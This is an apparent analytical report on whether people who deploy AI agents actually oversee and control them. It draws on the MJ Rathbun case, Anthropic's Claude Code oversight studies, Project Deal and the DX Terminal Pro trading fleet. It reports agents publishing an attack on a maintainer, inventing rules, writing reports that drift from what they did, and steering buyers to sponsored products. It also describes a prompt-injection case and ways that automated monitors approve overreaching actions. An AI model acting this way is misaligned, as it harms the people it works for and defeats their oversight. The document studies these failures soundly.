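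The operator said they supervised the agent with "five to ten word replies". When it told them someone had commented on its code, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it appeared. When the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it to "act more professional". They did not explain why they left it running for six more days. Shambaugh asked them to shut it down, and its account then went quiet.

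The best independent evidence is the agent's public activity log on GitHub, where volunteers manage matplotlib's code. In his third post, Shambaugh used the log to show that the agent worked for 59 hours without a long break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. He later told an interviewer that someone could have steered the agent for part of that time but clearly not for all of it (*The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Weiss, 2026).

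The log cannot show whether the operator ordered the attack, because one private message would have been enough and could have left no trace on GitHub. No other activity logs are available, so the claims about short replies and not reading the post rest mainly on the operator's word. The statement's wording is also unreliable, since one line says that the operator "did tell it what to say", presumably a slip for "did not".

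Some of the evidence supporting the operator is weaker than it looks. The agent's personality file, SOUL.md, contained lines such as "Don't stand down", which would help explain the attack. The operator's copy matches one the agent had published, except for a few missing lines at the end. But the operator could post to the agent's blog, so both copies may have come from the same person. The agent also commented that it had received guidance only after the attack, but it also said that it had deployed itself and given itself the guidance.

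Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent had acted alone, a 20 percent chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human had posed as an AI. He was well informed, but these are one person's estimates, and he was also the victim. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but noted that it would also be trivial to prompt one to do it "while staying in full control". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* pointed out that much of the supposed AI behaviour on Moltbook had clearly been human activity.

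The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) lists the agent's deployer as unknown. Shambaugh told Weiss that to identify the operator, someone would have to subpoena GitHub for an email address and then subpoena Google, and that even this might not work. If the operator paid any of the model companies, there may also be a payment record.

The operator was not quite a nominal principal, because they were not on record and could have shut the agent down as soon as they knew about the attack. But they had arranged things so that they would learn what it had done only afterwards. If a verified name had been on file, Shambaugh would have known on the first day whom to ask to stop the agent, which might have saved most of a week. The name would not have prevented the attack or shown whether the operator ordered it. An operator who had ordered it would have good reason to claim that the agent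 acted alone.

### Telling a nominal principal from a real one

LoPucki suggests that investigators consider whether the people named as a company's owners could plausibly control it. An investigator could ask the same about the person named as an AI agent's principal. A World Bank study that LoPucki cites found that front men usually confess when the police come after them. The study distinguished front men from professional service providers, so a professional nominee may be less likely to confess.

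| Sign of a nominal principal | How someone could hide it |
|---|---|
| The same name is on record for hundreds of unrelated agents | Pay many people to front a few agents each |
| The person can't say what the agent is for or why it made its last purchase | Have the agent write them a briefing before the interview |
| Someone else holds the passwords, recovery email or signing key | Register everything to the front person and share access privately |
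| The person receives a flat fee and the profits go elsewhere | Pay the profits into their account, then move them on as loan repayments |
| The person has never changed an instruction or cancelled an order | Schedule a few harmless changes and cancellations |
| The person can't pause the agent when asked | Relay the request to whoever can |

Most of these signs can have innocent explanations. A shop owner whose agent does good work may have no reason to cancel anything, and one who relies on a technical friend may not have the signing key. A person who has fronted for one agent may look more convincing than a busy owner who can't remember last week's order. Several signs together are better evidence than any one alone, partly because faking them all takes more work. AI makes some of the faking easy, though. A nominee director with 770 companies could not have kept up with them all, but a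 front person with 770 agents could get a fresh summary of each one every morning.

Asking the person to do something tests more than their knowledge. When several people might have claimed to be MJ Rathbun's operator, Shambaugh asked claimants to send him a unique key and then post it on one of the agent's accounts. Posting it would show that the claimant could use the account, or knew someone who could, but not who had been giving the agent instructions a week earlier.

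Control is harder to fake when the person on record is asked without warning to pause the agent, especially within a few minutes. The cookware buyer's acquaintance would have to reach him at once, and he would have to be awake and willing to help. He could avoid this by giving her a pause button. She would then pass the test honestly, since she could stop the agent until he took the button away. But he would still choose what it bought and receive the alerts, so she would not know when to press the button.

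## Do principals notice and understand what their agents do?

A genuine owner, like a front person, may not know when to stop her agent. She may hold every password and care about the results, yet approve an order without taking in its details, or accept a bad price because she doesn't know what a good one would be.

Most of the evidence comes from programming, where people use agents most. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through its developer service. Finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few percent at most. Supervision may be harder for a shop owner whose agent orders mugs, because she can't test the order the way programmers can usually test code by running it.

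### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic studied how people use Claude Code, its programming agent. At the time, the agent asked the user to approve each action unless the user turned these requests off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn is the work that follows one message from the user), compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions.

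Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they change how they supervise agents rather than simply supervising less. Beginners check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures more skeptically, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubled, but about 91 percent of turns still ran without an interruption.

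Neither reading shows whether people interrupted when they needed to. Interrupting 9 percent of turns would be impressive if the agent went wrong in 9 percent of them, but poor if it went wrong in 30 percent. Many interruptions were also unrelated to catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, about a third supplied a correction or missing technical details, while others came from people who were tired of waiting or already had what they needed.

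The experienced users may also be unusual. The study covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by its publication in February must have averaged about five a day. Anthropic adds that such users may take on harder tasks, which need more input from them regardless of experience.

People were less involved in complex work. Anthropic estimated that a human had some part in 87 percent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on the most complex, and it regards both figures as upper bounds. Claude Code partly made up for this by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks. That helps only when the agent can tell that it is unsure, and an agent that has mistaken a case of twelve mugs for a single mug would have no reason to ask.

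### What people approve when an agent asks

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced most of these approval requests with an automated check, which it made the default for most individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the research firm running the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

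The testers caught 13.6 percent of the commands, while the automated check blocked 89 percent of them. Testers caught about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The automated check did equally well throughout.

The decline looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests closely after approving many of them. But fatigue can't fully explain it, because even testers who had seen few requests let through about five in six dangerous commands. The testers may also have shown automation bias, the tendency to go along with what an automated system proposes instead of looking for evidence oneself. They also had little to lose, since they weren't working on their own projects.

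Adding human review to the automated check would hardly have helped, because the testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check let through.

Anthropic had a product decision to justify, and the experiment involved coding, not payments. A shop owner spending her own money might read more carefully than a paid tester. She would also be looking for a different kind of mistake. A command that wipes a database would alarm any programmer who read it, but an order for 300 mugs is a mistake only if the shop doesn't need them. The comparison also provides little evidence about careful reviewers. In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic told people who carefully approve every action that switching to the check was "arguably a regression". It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

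In everyday use, people approved 97 percent of Claude Code's requests for permission to take a single action. Most requests are harmless, so even an attentive user would approve nearly all of them, and the high rate doesn't show that people were careless. Users rejected 39 percent of the whole plans that Claude Code proposed, which suggests that they do consider some decisions. However, they may reject a plan because they have changed their minds, not because they have found a mistake.

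The experiment closest to shopping is in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which tested 113 Americans from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions. In the group that had to approve every action, people allowed 40 percent of the unnecessary ones, and about a third of them approved the lounge pass. They spent an average of about eight seconds on each decision.

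Some of these people may simply have wanted the lounge pass, especially as the money wasn't real. Nearly nine in ten let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which is a minor matter. Still, people often agreed to let the agent spend money on things nobody had asked for. They also reported feeling in control, whichever method Yan gave them for granting permission.

### Project Deal

A principal who reads everything may still be unable to tell a good deal from a bad one. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents traded people's belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each employee's answers became their agent's standing instructions. The agents had $100 each to spend, and they posted listings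 and haggled on the office chat system. No human approved the deals or could intervene in a negotiation.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one market was real, and participants did not learn which until they had answered a survey. The real market used only Opus, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met and exchanged the goods.

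People with the weaker model, Haiku, completed about two fewer deals on average and got worse prices. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in markets where the median price was $12. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, while an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

The participants did not seem to notice a difference between Haiku and Opus agents. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 in the middle. The average was 4.06 for deals made by Haiku agents and 4.05 for deals made by Opus agents. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their result in the Opus market higher and 11 ranked their result in the Haiku market higher.

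This is weak evidence that people notice nothing. The 17 to 11 split favors the better model, but if people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. Twenty-eight people are too few to distinguish failing to notice from noticing a little. Of the 69 participants, 52 finished the survey. People were also ranking everything they had bought and sold, so someone could reasonably prefer a market where they got a book they wanted to one where they saved three dollars. The fairness average could hide disagreement too, because ratings of 1 and 7 average to 4.

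The participants had an advantage over ordinary customers because they could see how all four markets had turned out. The owner of the folding bike could compare $38 with $65. Someone with a single agent would see only the $38 and might think it a decent price for a broken bike.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices. Buyers who gave it paid no less. A principal could therefore give clear instructions, see the agent adopt the right tone, and wrongly conclude that the instructions were working.

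One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. He would probably have caught the duplicate immediately if the agent had asked him first. Asking the bike's owner to approve a sale at $38 would have helped much less.

### Three causes of not understanding

Sometimes an agent does too much for anyone to follow. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that each user message set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. In the kitchenware shop, the owner decided to buy 25 white mugs, and the agent chose the wrong product code.

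People may also pay too little attention to agent actions they could understand. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when they were short of time. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit or time pressure rather than growing trust. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants overseeing agents on manipulative websites often missed actions while switching between the agent's written plan and the live screen.

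Paying less attention can be sensible. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), one regular AI user said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." If an agent has placed fifty good orders for $14 mugs, checking the next one may not be worth the time. But those orders are little evidence of how it will handle its first large order.

The owner of the folding bike, by contrast, had no standard to judge the result by. They saw only one price, so they couldn't tell that another agent could get $27 more. Even when a standard exists, it can be hard to apply. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks with written requirements and an agent to do the coding. Some of the agent's solutions passed the basic automatic tests but broke one of the requirements. Participants missed 43 of these 71 hidden defects, and in 34 of those 43 cases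 they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Skill in the programming language helped people catch the hidden defects. Beginners caught 17 percent and advanced programmers caught 57 percent, although the groups had only six and seven people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If the same holds for purchasing, a shopkeeper who knows wholesale prices may supervise a purchasing agent better than someone who has used agents for years.

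An obvious failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the hidden defect. The samples are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, but the results suggest that a principal who has just had an order go wrong will soon become less careful again.

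### Summaries and plans

A principal who can't follow everything an agent does can read a summary, but the agent usually writes it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with logs of their actions in 5,851 real coding sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A summary can safely omit actions that don't matter, but the share mentioned was no larger in sessions that later needed human correction. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than what it had done.

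Presenting an agent's work more clearly doesn't always help people judge it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned a web-browsing agent's display to show the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with the new display, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier test with the original display, an agent ordering pizza reported that it had added three items to the shopping cart, and the participant believed it, although the cart contained only two.

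A summary is more useful if it comes from an independent record and shows what the action awaiting approval would do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file. The agent then asks permission to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks innocent, so the user cannot tell from the request that the file contains the full invoices.

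Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge requests of this kind, including some about procurement. Each person used one of four displays and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
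| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further, but the difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. The display also put the user's original instructions next to the action, so reviewers could compare the two. People using the display still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took twice as long over each decision as people who saw only a short description. Someone approving forty orders a day might not keep spending that long on each one.

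Approving a plan is a better remedy for inattention, since it replaces dozens of small decisions with one larger one. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent proposes a plan that the user can edit before approving. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* says users tend to care most about decisions at this level, which fits the 39 percent rejection rate. But users may approve a plan without reading it carefully. *Waypoint* (2026) makes this point about HULA, a tool whose users approved 82 percent of the coding plans it generated.

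An agent can also carry out a correct plan incorrectly. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a single step. The shop owner would have approved a plan to "order 25 white enamel mugs from the usual supplier", which doesn't have to include a product code.

A plan written in ordinary prose also does not stop the agent from doing something else. A signed AP2 mandate can stop it, but hers contained the wrong code.

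### A second AI as monitor

An AI monitor can read every action without getting tired, so it handles volume and inattention well. The monitor in Claude Code sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. A quick first stage approves most actions, and anything it flags goes to a second stage that reasons before deciding. If the monitor blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

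The monitor still needs a standard to judge the agent's actions against. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automated checks in three products, including Claude Code. In one task, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the check approves the deletion. Across the products, the checks approved between 54 and 93 percent of actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised.

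This seems to conflict with Anthropic's own experiment, in which its check blocked 89 percent of clearly dangerous commands. The results probably differ mainly because Yang and colleagues tested actions that were wrong because of limits the user had usually left unstated. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A more capable model can't reliably guess such rules, and switching to one did not help in two of the products. In Claude Code, it reduced errors only because the new model refused to give verdicts, and the product blocks an action when it gets no verdict.

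The checks worked much better when Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating which files or services the agent could touch. The checks then approved 8 to 26 percent of bad actions, down from 67 to 92 percent, and blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents themselves received the same sentence and started again, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. These results are close to a best case, because the researchers took the limits from the test's answer key, and real users seldom know every limit they will want.

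A principal who relies on a monitor still controls the instructions and limits it applies. She can usually add rules, decide the cases it refers to her, and switch it off. The operator chooses the model behind it and how cautious it is by default. She is also much less likely to notice mistakes, since she will rarely see an action that the monitor wrongly approves until its effects appear. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes the work of checking as moving elsewhere. Some of it moves to the start, when somebody has to decide what the agent may do.

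People seem reluctant to decide that in advance. Yan asked 35 of the participants to set standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 about spending money. When the agent asked those 31 people about the lounge pass, 19 bought it. Overall, this group blocked fewer of the unnecessary actions than people who had set no rules and reviewed each action individually.

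The kitchenware shop owner also put off the decision when she kept her spending limit at $5,000. A $400 limit would have covered the $350 she meant to spend, and ordinary software would have refused the $4,200 order without an AI monitor. But only she knew that the café's purchase was a one-off, so she still had to tell the agent or check the order herself.

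## Whose choices decide what an agent does with a principal's money?

The operator's software combines a principal's instruction with other text, such as standing rules, market data and notes on the agent's earlier actions, before sending it to the model. The operator can change what the agent buys by changing that other text, without changing the principal's instruction. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from cryptocurrency trading, where one company recorded thousands of agents running on the same software with different people's money.

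### DX Terminal Pro

DX Research Group (DXRG), which builds experimental trading systems, ran DX Terminal Pro for 21 days in February and March 2026. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*. Each of 3,505 people put real ether, a cryptocurrency, into an account for one agent to trade. Every agent used the same model, Qwen3, and could trade the same 12 memecoins, tokens with a joke theme and usually no business behind them. About every five minutes, the software sent the model an update on the market and the account, and the model had to buy, sell or do nothing. Each trade cost 2.3 percent in fees. From time to time, the system eliminated the token with the lowest market value and compensated its holders.

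Owners could not choose ordinary trades, but they could set five sliders, each from 1 to 5, for how often to trade, how much risk to take, how much to spend at once, how long to hold a token and how widely to spread the money. They could also write strategies in plain language, each with a priority and an expiry date. They could pause the agent, withdraw unspent ether, close the account or order an emergency sale. Ordinary software capped the size of each trade, and the agent could not withdraw money or change its owner's settings.

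At the launch, DXRG (2026) announced that everyone had the same model and hardware, and that human strategy was "the only variable". That was a fair description of the competition between owners, because with identical software, any difference in their agents' results had to come from the owners' settings, timing and luck. But anything DXRG wrote into the shared software affected every agent at once, so its effects showed up in DXRG's own tests and not in comparisons between owners.

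Barton and colleagues built the system they studied. They make the software around a model, so they have an interest in showing that this software matters. They also had logs that nobody else has, and they reported that most of their users lost money.

### What the agents acted on

DXRG revised the agents' prompt 24 times before the launch and tested the changes by replaying saved market situations. In one version, the sentence "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees" was in the eighth paragraph, and agents cited the fee in 3 percent of their written reasoning. DXRG then moved the sentence to the first paragraph, keeping the model, the wording and the market the same, and the figure rose to 74 percent.

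Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that the reasons a model writes down may differ from what drove its decision. So the jump to 74 percent shows that the agents wrote more about fees, but it is weaker evidence about how they traded. In another test, which measured the trades themselves, DXRG added percentages to the prompt as a rough guide to how often an agent should hold off at each level of the activity slider. The agents treated the percentages as targets, and those at level 5 traded on 8.3 percent of their turns, compared with 10.7 percent at level 3 and 12.9 percent at level 4. An owner who turned the slider all the way up would have got a less active agent, and she couldn't have known this from her own settings. DXRG removed the percentages before the launch, and the slider worked properly again.

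In the pre-launch tests, the agents also cited made-up rules, such as "Rule A", in 57 percent of their decisions to sell. DXRG removed wording that sounded like law, told the agents that their past decisions were not precedents, and forbade invented rules. The share fell to 3 percent, but several changes were made together, so it is hard to say which one worked.

Fabrication returned when agents traded real money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports it in 13.3 percent of trades early in the live run and 6.1 percent by the end. Among decisions to do nothing, the share stayed between 41 and 54 percent. The live trade figures cover all trades, so they can't be compared directly with the 3 percent for sales. Even so, agents holding real money often did nothing for reasons that neither the owner nor DXRG had given them.

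When a slider and a written strategy conflicted, agents mostly followed the slider. Agents on the lowest activity setting whose owners wrote insistent strategies traded on 3.95 percent of turns, against the 1.51 percent that Barton and colleagues give for comparison. The strategies had some effect, but agents on the highest setting traded on 16.8 percent of turns. The prompt ranked medium-priority strategies above the sliders, so the agents did not quite follow DXRG's written order of precedence.

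DXRG even decided what an owner's slider settings meant, because it wrote the text that conveyed them to the model. If an owner set risk to 1 or 2, the final version of the prompt included the line "Prefer tokens with some track record." At 4 or 5, it described new launches and little-traded tokens as valid candidates.

### The rush into FEET

On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought a token called FEET within one hour. At the peak, agents made 441 purchases in a minute. The agents could not message each other. DXRG's *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, explains that all the agents were reading the same market data. Each purchase changed the figures that other agents saw on their next turn, which made FEET look more attractive.

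Barton and colleagues think the shared model and prompt probably made the rush bigger, but they do not claim to have isolated the cause. People also rush to buy rising tokens, and some owners may have told their agents to do so. Rerunning the hour with several models and prompts would help identify the cause.

As evidence that the agents did not all behave alike, they also note that 92.9 percent of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents were both buying and selling the same token. However, a period counts even if it has only one sale among hundreds of purchases, so this figure is compatible with a great deal of herding.

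Each of the 1,544 purchases traces to the account of the person who funded it, but no owner picked FEET that afternoon, because owners could not pick trades. No one at DXRG picked it either, as DXRG had stopped changing the software before the run began.

### Who made money

16.2 percent of accounts finished in profit, and the median account returned about 49 percent of what its owner deposited. Together, owners withdrew 92 percent of the ether they deposited, which suggests that larger accounts did better or that a few large gains offset many losses.

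Owners who gave concrete instructions, such as a price at which to sell, finished in profit 4.2 times as often as a comparison group, which the two papers describe differently. The group is owners who made vague requests, such as asking the agent to pick winners, in the first paper and "the median" in the second. The first description is more plausible, because a comparison with the overall rate of 16.2 percent would mean that 68 percent of the owners with concrete instructions made money, and the highest rate Barton and colleagues report for any active group is 41 percent.

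That best group was 87 owners who set the sliders and wrote strategies but never used the chat, so the 41 percent is about 36 people. The group may have done well because the agents could follow precise instructions. Its members may also have already been better traders, since nobody assigned owners to a style at random.

Owners who wrote their strategies mainly in Chinese did better than those who wrote mainly in English. Barton and colleagues first suspected that the model, Qwen3, understood Chinese strategies better because a Chinese company, Alibaba, made it. But the Chinese-language group also differed in how active and how specific its members were. If the model was part of the reason, DXRG's choice of model gave some owners an advantage unrelated to their strategy.

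### The successor fleet

Users of DXRG's next system, the DXAP live alpha, created more than 500 agents between June and August 2026, of which roughly 100 were active at a time. The agents traded perpetual futures, which are contracts for betting on a price with borrowed money. Most started with an imaginary $10,000 and traded at live prices, though a few users put in real money. Overall, the agents lost money. In a typical week in August, 15 percent of active agents were ahead, compared with 53 percent of a sample of human traders on the same exchange.

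Owners had the same five sliders and could again write strategies, but this time the written strategy overrode the sliders when the two conflicted. When a strategy called for more trading, agents routinely traded far more often than the frequency slider allowed. An owner who used the same words and settings in both systems could therefore have had a cautious agent in March and a hyperactive one in July. Barton and colleagues conclude that designers should decide deliberately which control takes priority, because users treat the sliders as commitments.

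The clearest evidence of the operator's influence comes from the list of assets that DXAP showed its agents. Out of about 100 assets, it listed the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most heavily traded. Agents made 46.5 percent of their new trades in the listed assets, compared with an expected 8.9 percent if they had chosen at random. That proves little by itself, since a trader might look for fast-moving assets anyway.

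Barton and colleagues therefore compared assets on either side of the cut-off. The third- and fourth-biggest gainers are usually in much the same position in the market, but only the third made DXRG's list of gainers. Agents picked assets just inside the cut-off 1.75 times as often as those just outside it (plausible range 1.49 to 2.06). If DXRG had listed four gainers instead of three, some of the owners' money would have gone into different assets.

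Some choices came down to chance. DXRG gave several models each saved situation three times and required them to trade. The Qwen3.7 models, one of which ran most of the fleet, changed their choice of asset or direction in around 90 to 95 percent of situations. The test exaggerates the effect, because a real agent could have declined to trade, and the varying choices performed about equally well. But an owner who asked why her agent had bought one asset rather than another might have got a confident explanation for a nearly random choice.

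One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a deleted strategy, and it was still citing that strategy's text three weeks later. The owner was no longer directing those trades, although the current settings would have looked correct.

### Developer, operator, platform and user

In a later version of *Agents Aren't Agents*, Cheong and colleagues trace control to the model's training, the standing prompt, the tools, the safety filters and the software that runs them. They argue that users can neither observe nor change any of these.

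| Who | What they decide | In DX Terminal Pro | In the kitchenware shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model weighs instructions, and its habits | Alibaba trained Qwen3 | An AI company trains the model that reads the owner's request |
| Operator | The prompt, the tools and what the settings mean | DXRG wrote the prompt and turned slider numbers into sentences | A software company decides how many suppliers the agent compares |
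| Platform | Which options exist, how they appear and what they cost | DXRG ran the market of 12 tokens and its eliminations | A wholesale website ranks the mugs |
| User | The goal, the preferences and the budget | Owners set sliders, wrote strategies and could pause | The owner asks for 25 mugs and sets a spending limit |

The developer can train a model to give some parties' instructions more weight than others'. OpenAI has some rules that neither the companies building on its models nor their users can override, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that after the October 2026 update, OpenAI sets the boundaries, the companies direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both.

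*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, similarly lists three "principals" whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, operators and users. A purchase can therefore have three principals in Anthropic's sense but only one on the payment record. Claude should also respect an operator's reasonable product decisions "without requiring justification". If the software company behind the mug-buying agent restricts it to a list of approved suppliers, the model would normally follow the list without asking why. A business could hardly build a product on a model that argued about every design choice, but the shop owner may not know that the list exists.

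Training also gives models habits that nobody asked for. In a separate DXRG test, which the first paper describes, researchers swapped the names of tokens but kept the market statistics the same. Models chose tokens named after animals more often than others, even when they cited market data to explain their choice. The team found similar name biases in Claude, GPT, Grok and Qwen. Even an owner who wrote a careful strategy would have had little reason to tell the agent to ignore token names.

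An operator may also deliberately influence an agent against the user's interest. Cheong and colleagues cite a test by Wu and others of 23 language models making shopping recommendations. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. A customer's bank statement would not show whether an operator had done this.

A principal who also operates the agent can avoid part of the problem. *AllPath* (2026) describes a personal trading agent that trades with simulated money and proposes changes to its own trading rules. A human reviewer vetoed two proposals in which automatic checks had found no flaws. In DX Terminal Pro, owners could edit their own strategies but had no veto over the shared prompt.

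### The case that the owners were in control

There is a good argument that the owners in DX Terminal Pro controlled their agents. All five sliders moved behaviour in the intended direction during the live run. The activity slider changed how often agents traded by a factor of six. Agents on the lowest trade-size setting spent about 2 percent of their available ether on a purchase, and those on the highest spent about 95 percent. Owners could also stop all trading by pausing the agent. They knew they were joining an experiment and could lose everything, and DXRG did not quietly change the software during the run.

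In the successor fleet, when owners named a level of borrowing in their strategies, agents followed it closely, with a correlation of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect match). The owners' settings also mattered for the worst losses. The exchange liquidated 205 positions, meaning it closed them because losses had used up the trader's stake. Of these, 128 came from agents that chased rising or falling prices with the frequency slider at 5, although these agents held only about 11 percent of all positions. Agents with the same style and a lower frequency setting had no liquidations in 411 positions.

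Barton and colleagues say that the "operating layer" determines behaviour more than anything in the written strategies. Their term covers everything between the user's instruction and the finished trade, including the sliders, which the owners set. Their finding is therefore partly evidence that the owners' choices determine behaviour, and does not by itself show that the operator was in charge.

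Someone who buys an index fund doesn't choose any of the shares either, and few people would say she has lost control of her money. She has chosen a rule for picking shares and can sell when she likes. The comparison works fairly well for the owners' budgets and their appetite for risk, but less well for the choice of token, because an index fund publishes its rule. A DX Terminal Pro owner could not have looked up a rule and learned from it to expect FEET on 1 March. Even DXRG learned only by testing that moving a sentence could make its agents preoccupied with fees.

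The owners therefore had considerable control over how much money was at risk and how often it moved, but much less over which tokens it went into. DXRG had more influence over the choice of tokens, but it was not fully in control either, because some of that influence was accidental and the effects of its own prompt surprised it. Control was similarly divided in Project Deal, where participants chose what to sell and at what price, while Anthropic decided which model would bargain for them.

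### Finding out who steered a trade

A record of the trade and the account behind it identifies the funder but omits most of what led to the trade. DXRG kept a much fuller log, which links each trade to the owner's settings, the complete prompt, the model's stated reasoning and the result of every automatic check. The company told the Financial Stability Board that such logs can show whether a bad outcome came from the prompt, out-of-date information, the model, how the trade was executed or the user's own objective.

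That is plausible for some faults. A log could show that an agent was following a deleted strategy, or that an owner had asked for a permanent holding while setting the slider for quick sales. But a log of one account would not reveal the effect of moving the sentence about fees, because the prompt would look reasonable with the sentence in either place. DXRG found that effect by running the same situations with each placement and comparing the results.

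An owner who wanted to do the same would need the operator's prompt, the model and the saved market data. She would also have to run the test many times, because a model whose answers often vary could give a different one even if nobody had moved anything. The kitchenware shop owner would have the same difficulty if her purchasing software compared only three suppliers and she suspected that a fourth was cheaper. Her payment record would show whom she paid, but to learn whether the short list had determined the choice, someone would have to repeat the order with the fourth supplier included, and the software company would have to allow it.

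## Can a principal stop an agent before the harm is done?

Repeating an order can explain a bad purchase afterwards, but somebody can prevent one only by stopping the agent while it is still spending, or at least before the supplier ships. The principal can pause the software, revoke the agent's credential, freeze the account or try to recall the payment, but none of these stops everything.

Suppose the kitchenware shop owner has a second agent that buys online advertisements at $50 each, using a business credit card with a $20,000 limit. One afternoon, a fault makes it buy the same advertisement over and over.

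| Method | Who can use it | How long it usually takes | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the software | Anyone with access to the agent's controls, such as the owner or the operator | Seconds, if the software checks for a pause before each action | Sub-agents on other systems, orders already placed, the card itself |
| Revoke the credential | Whoever issued it, often a wallet or the operator at the owner's request | Seconds at the issuer, but some sellers may accept it until it expires | Purchases already approved, the agent's other credentials |
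| Freeze the card or account | The owner or the bank | Seconds in an app, longer by phone | Payments already approved, orders on credit, other accounts |
| Recall the payment | The owner, through her bank, which often needs the recipient's side to cooperate | Days or weeks, and it may fail | The agent, which can go on spending |

A pause button stops only the software it belongs to. If the advertising agent has given part of the job to a sub-agent run by another company, the sub-agent may carry on with the card number it already has.

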